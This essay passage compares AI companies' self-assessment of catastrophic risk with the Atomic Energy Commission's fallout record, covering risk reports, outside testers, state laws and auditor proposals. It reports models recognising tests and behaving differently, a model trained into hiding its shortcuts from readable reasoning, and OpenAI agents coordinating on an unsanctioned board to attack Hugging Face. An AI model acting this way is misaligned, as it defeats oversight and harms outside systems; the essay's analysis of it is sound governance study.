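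Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims meant to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic listed weaknesses in its own case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It had revised two of its danger thresholds since the previous report. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment. A company that writes the thresholds and then decides whether it has crossed them is in much the same position as Gordon Dunning, who wrote safety criteria and then reviewed Harold Knapp's iodine estimate, which challenged them.

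In June 2026, Anthropic assessed its Mythos 5 model and rated the overall alignment risk very low. In September it raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents, and still released Fable 5.1. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran its own tests and agreed with Anthropic on a separate question, whether the model could automate AI research.

Outside testers need the company's permission to see an unreleased model, and sometimes to publish. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that its other published reports had not needed such approval. METR can also be in a stronger position, as when it published its own report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable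 and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to that report, which came out four days before the models launched.

The federal government can also delay a release, though its authority to do so is unclear. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. In August officials privately briefed leading companies on a new review framework. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense* points out that companies could decline to take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework, which annoyed smaller AI companies. In 1955, even the Commission gave its fallout criteria to reporters who asked for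 them.

### Where the cases match

The Commission was racing the Soviet Union, while AI companies are racing one another and their governments are racing too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a leaked Anthropic prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the dismissal of those warnings is the closest parallel to the Fermi permit.

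An organisation can hurry without taking more risk. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", so it set the safeguards to block too much rather than too little. They triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. This inconvenienced customers, whereas people downwind bore the consequences when the Commission averaged its fallout limits over longer periods.

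**Control of the evidence.** Public Health Service monitors worked under an agreement with the Commission, and outside testers of AI models are in a similar position. Other outsiders have only the published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, compares the card with earlier ones and with OpenAI's and Google's. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are and does not assess the models themselves.

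The documents AI developers publish can have important gaps. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a real choice, in 43 per cent of automated audits, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic gave readers little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour.

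A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the model always behaved well when it recognised a test, and never mistook real use for one. Then

true rate of bad behaviour = rate in the tests ÷ (1 − 0.43) = about 1.75 × rate in the tests.

That correction would be modest, but it assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any kind of test. If it recognised nearly every test of its most dangerous behaviour, a good score on those tests would be almost no evidence that the model was safe. Similarly, the gamma meters in St. George could work perfectly without measuring the dose from milk.

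The comparison with fallout is weaker for delayed or uncertain harm. A cancer may appear fifteen years after a test, but people often notice a hacked computer within days, and investigators can check a model's logs long after iodine-131 would have decayed. The catastrophes that worry AI developers most are more like the reactor accidents people feared in the 1960s. They have not happened, so nobody can measure their frequency. The Commission's 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe could not rule out a fairly high risk, and neither can a few years of AI use, especially as the models keep changing.

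AI companies keep their training methods secret from rivals, and they have good reason not to publish tests that would help someone make a weapon. The Commission also had good reasons for some of its secrecy. In both cases, a reader cannot easily tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient.

### Where they differ

Strictly speaking, AI companies have no dual mandate, because no law requires them to advance AI. But they have a structural conflict of interest, since they earn money from models whose dangers they assess. Any manufacturer that tests its own products has the same conflict, but in some industries someone else must approve the result. A drug company runs its own trials, for example, but the Food and Drug Administration examines the data before the company can sell the drug.

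AI developers also differ from the Commission in having rivals. The Commission employed or funded most of the American experts on fallout, while an AI researcher who clashes with one company can often join another. Competitors and outside critics can test a model once it is public. They can also attack the company's account of it, as Mowshowitz (2026) did in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". But competition discourages any one company from slowing down, and it does not expose a danger that all the companies share.

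Private companies do not have the immunity that defeated the downwinders in *Allen*. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that standard rules such as negligence and fraud could manage the risks if the authorities applied them to powerful people. Lawsuits are a useful deterrent for harms the size of the Hugging Face attack, but much less so for a catastrophe that a company could never pay for.

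Information about the Hugging Face attack also came out quickly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack happened in July and METR published its findings in August, whereas Edward Weiss's leukemia paper took more than thirteen years to reach the public.

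Google volunteered an embarrassing finding about its own training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, which people can read to check what it is doing. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty had trained the model not to mention its shortcuts, and anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the model had improved.

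This is better than the Commission's treatment of its reactor accident estimates, but the disclosure was fairly easy. The error supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and publishing it did not delay a product. The Commission also published a great deal of inconvenient data. Publishing a finding that forced a company to cancel a launch would be a harder test. Companies also do not always publish promptly. In 2025 Google released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model itself, and an expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

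### What the law requires

Three states now limit the companies' discretion. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two laws below, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in the third.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
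| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The whistleblower protections might have helped someone like Arthur Tamplin. Illinois is also the first state to require outside audits. But the penalties look small: New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue because the law covers only developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

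A larger weakness is that a company can publish a framework with low standards and then follow it. For this reason, ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold every framework to minimum standards. Congress could also remove some of the state rules, since a bipartisan House draft described in Axios' *AI+ Government* would override some state AI laws. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

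### Proposals for outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary safety accord. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight as its main elements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) objects that nobody can enforce it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

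The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further by licensing independent verification organisations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by pointing out that public companies do not certify their own accounts. But those companies pay their auditors, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts. If AI developers chose and paid the verifiers, a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. The government could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers or revoking the licences of those that do poor work.

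The administration has considered a different model. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator, with industry input, that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Unnamed people familiar with the plan likened the regulator to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is financed by the brokers it oversees. Such a regulator could hire people who understand the technology, and AI companies would find its decisions more predictable than the delays of June. It would also have to resist pressure from the firms whose expertise it needed. OpenAI (in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), Anthropic and Google have each published a plan for federal legislation. Their knowledge is useful to Congress, but Stoller's complaint that the industry is writing its own rules has some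 merit.

An independent auditor can do little better than the available tests allow, and one who relies on tests that the model recognises will make the same mistake as the company's staff. Auditors would need access to training records and to the model's behaviour in real use, including inside the company.

### Do the government's testers have to promote AI?

Some governments have put their AI testing institutes in departments that also promote industry. The United States put its institute in the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to help American business. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Britain put its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. These institutes do not build or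 sell models, so their conflict of interest is milder than the Commission's was in weapons testing, and closer to the one it had when it licensed private reactors.

The White House also has both aims. Its June executive order is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that month show that the administration was willing to slow companies down, at least for a while. But officials who use unpublished criteria can quietly relax them when the country seems to be falling behind.

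The push for more AI has already affected nuclear regulation. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that AI companies' claims about their urgent need for electricity have pressured regulators to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. The institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* adds that the President told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits, although both departments have reasons to speed up the adoption of AI.

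ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed an independent commission with members from both parties, like the Securities and Exchange Commission, and has discussed moving the American testing institute out of the Commerce Department. This would remove the promotional duty but would not by itself protect the commissioners from a president who wanted faster progress, as Christopher Hanson's dismissal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission showed.
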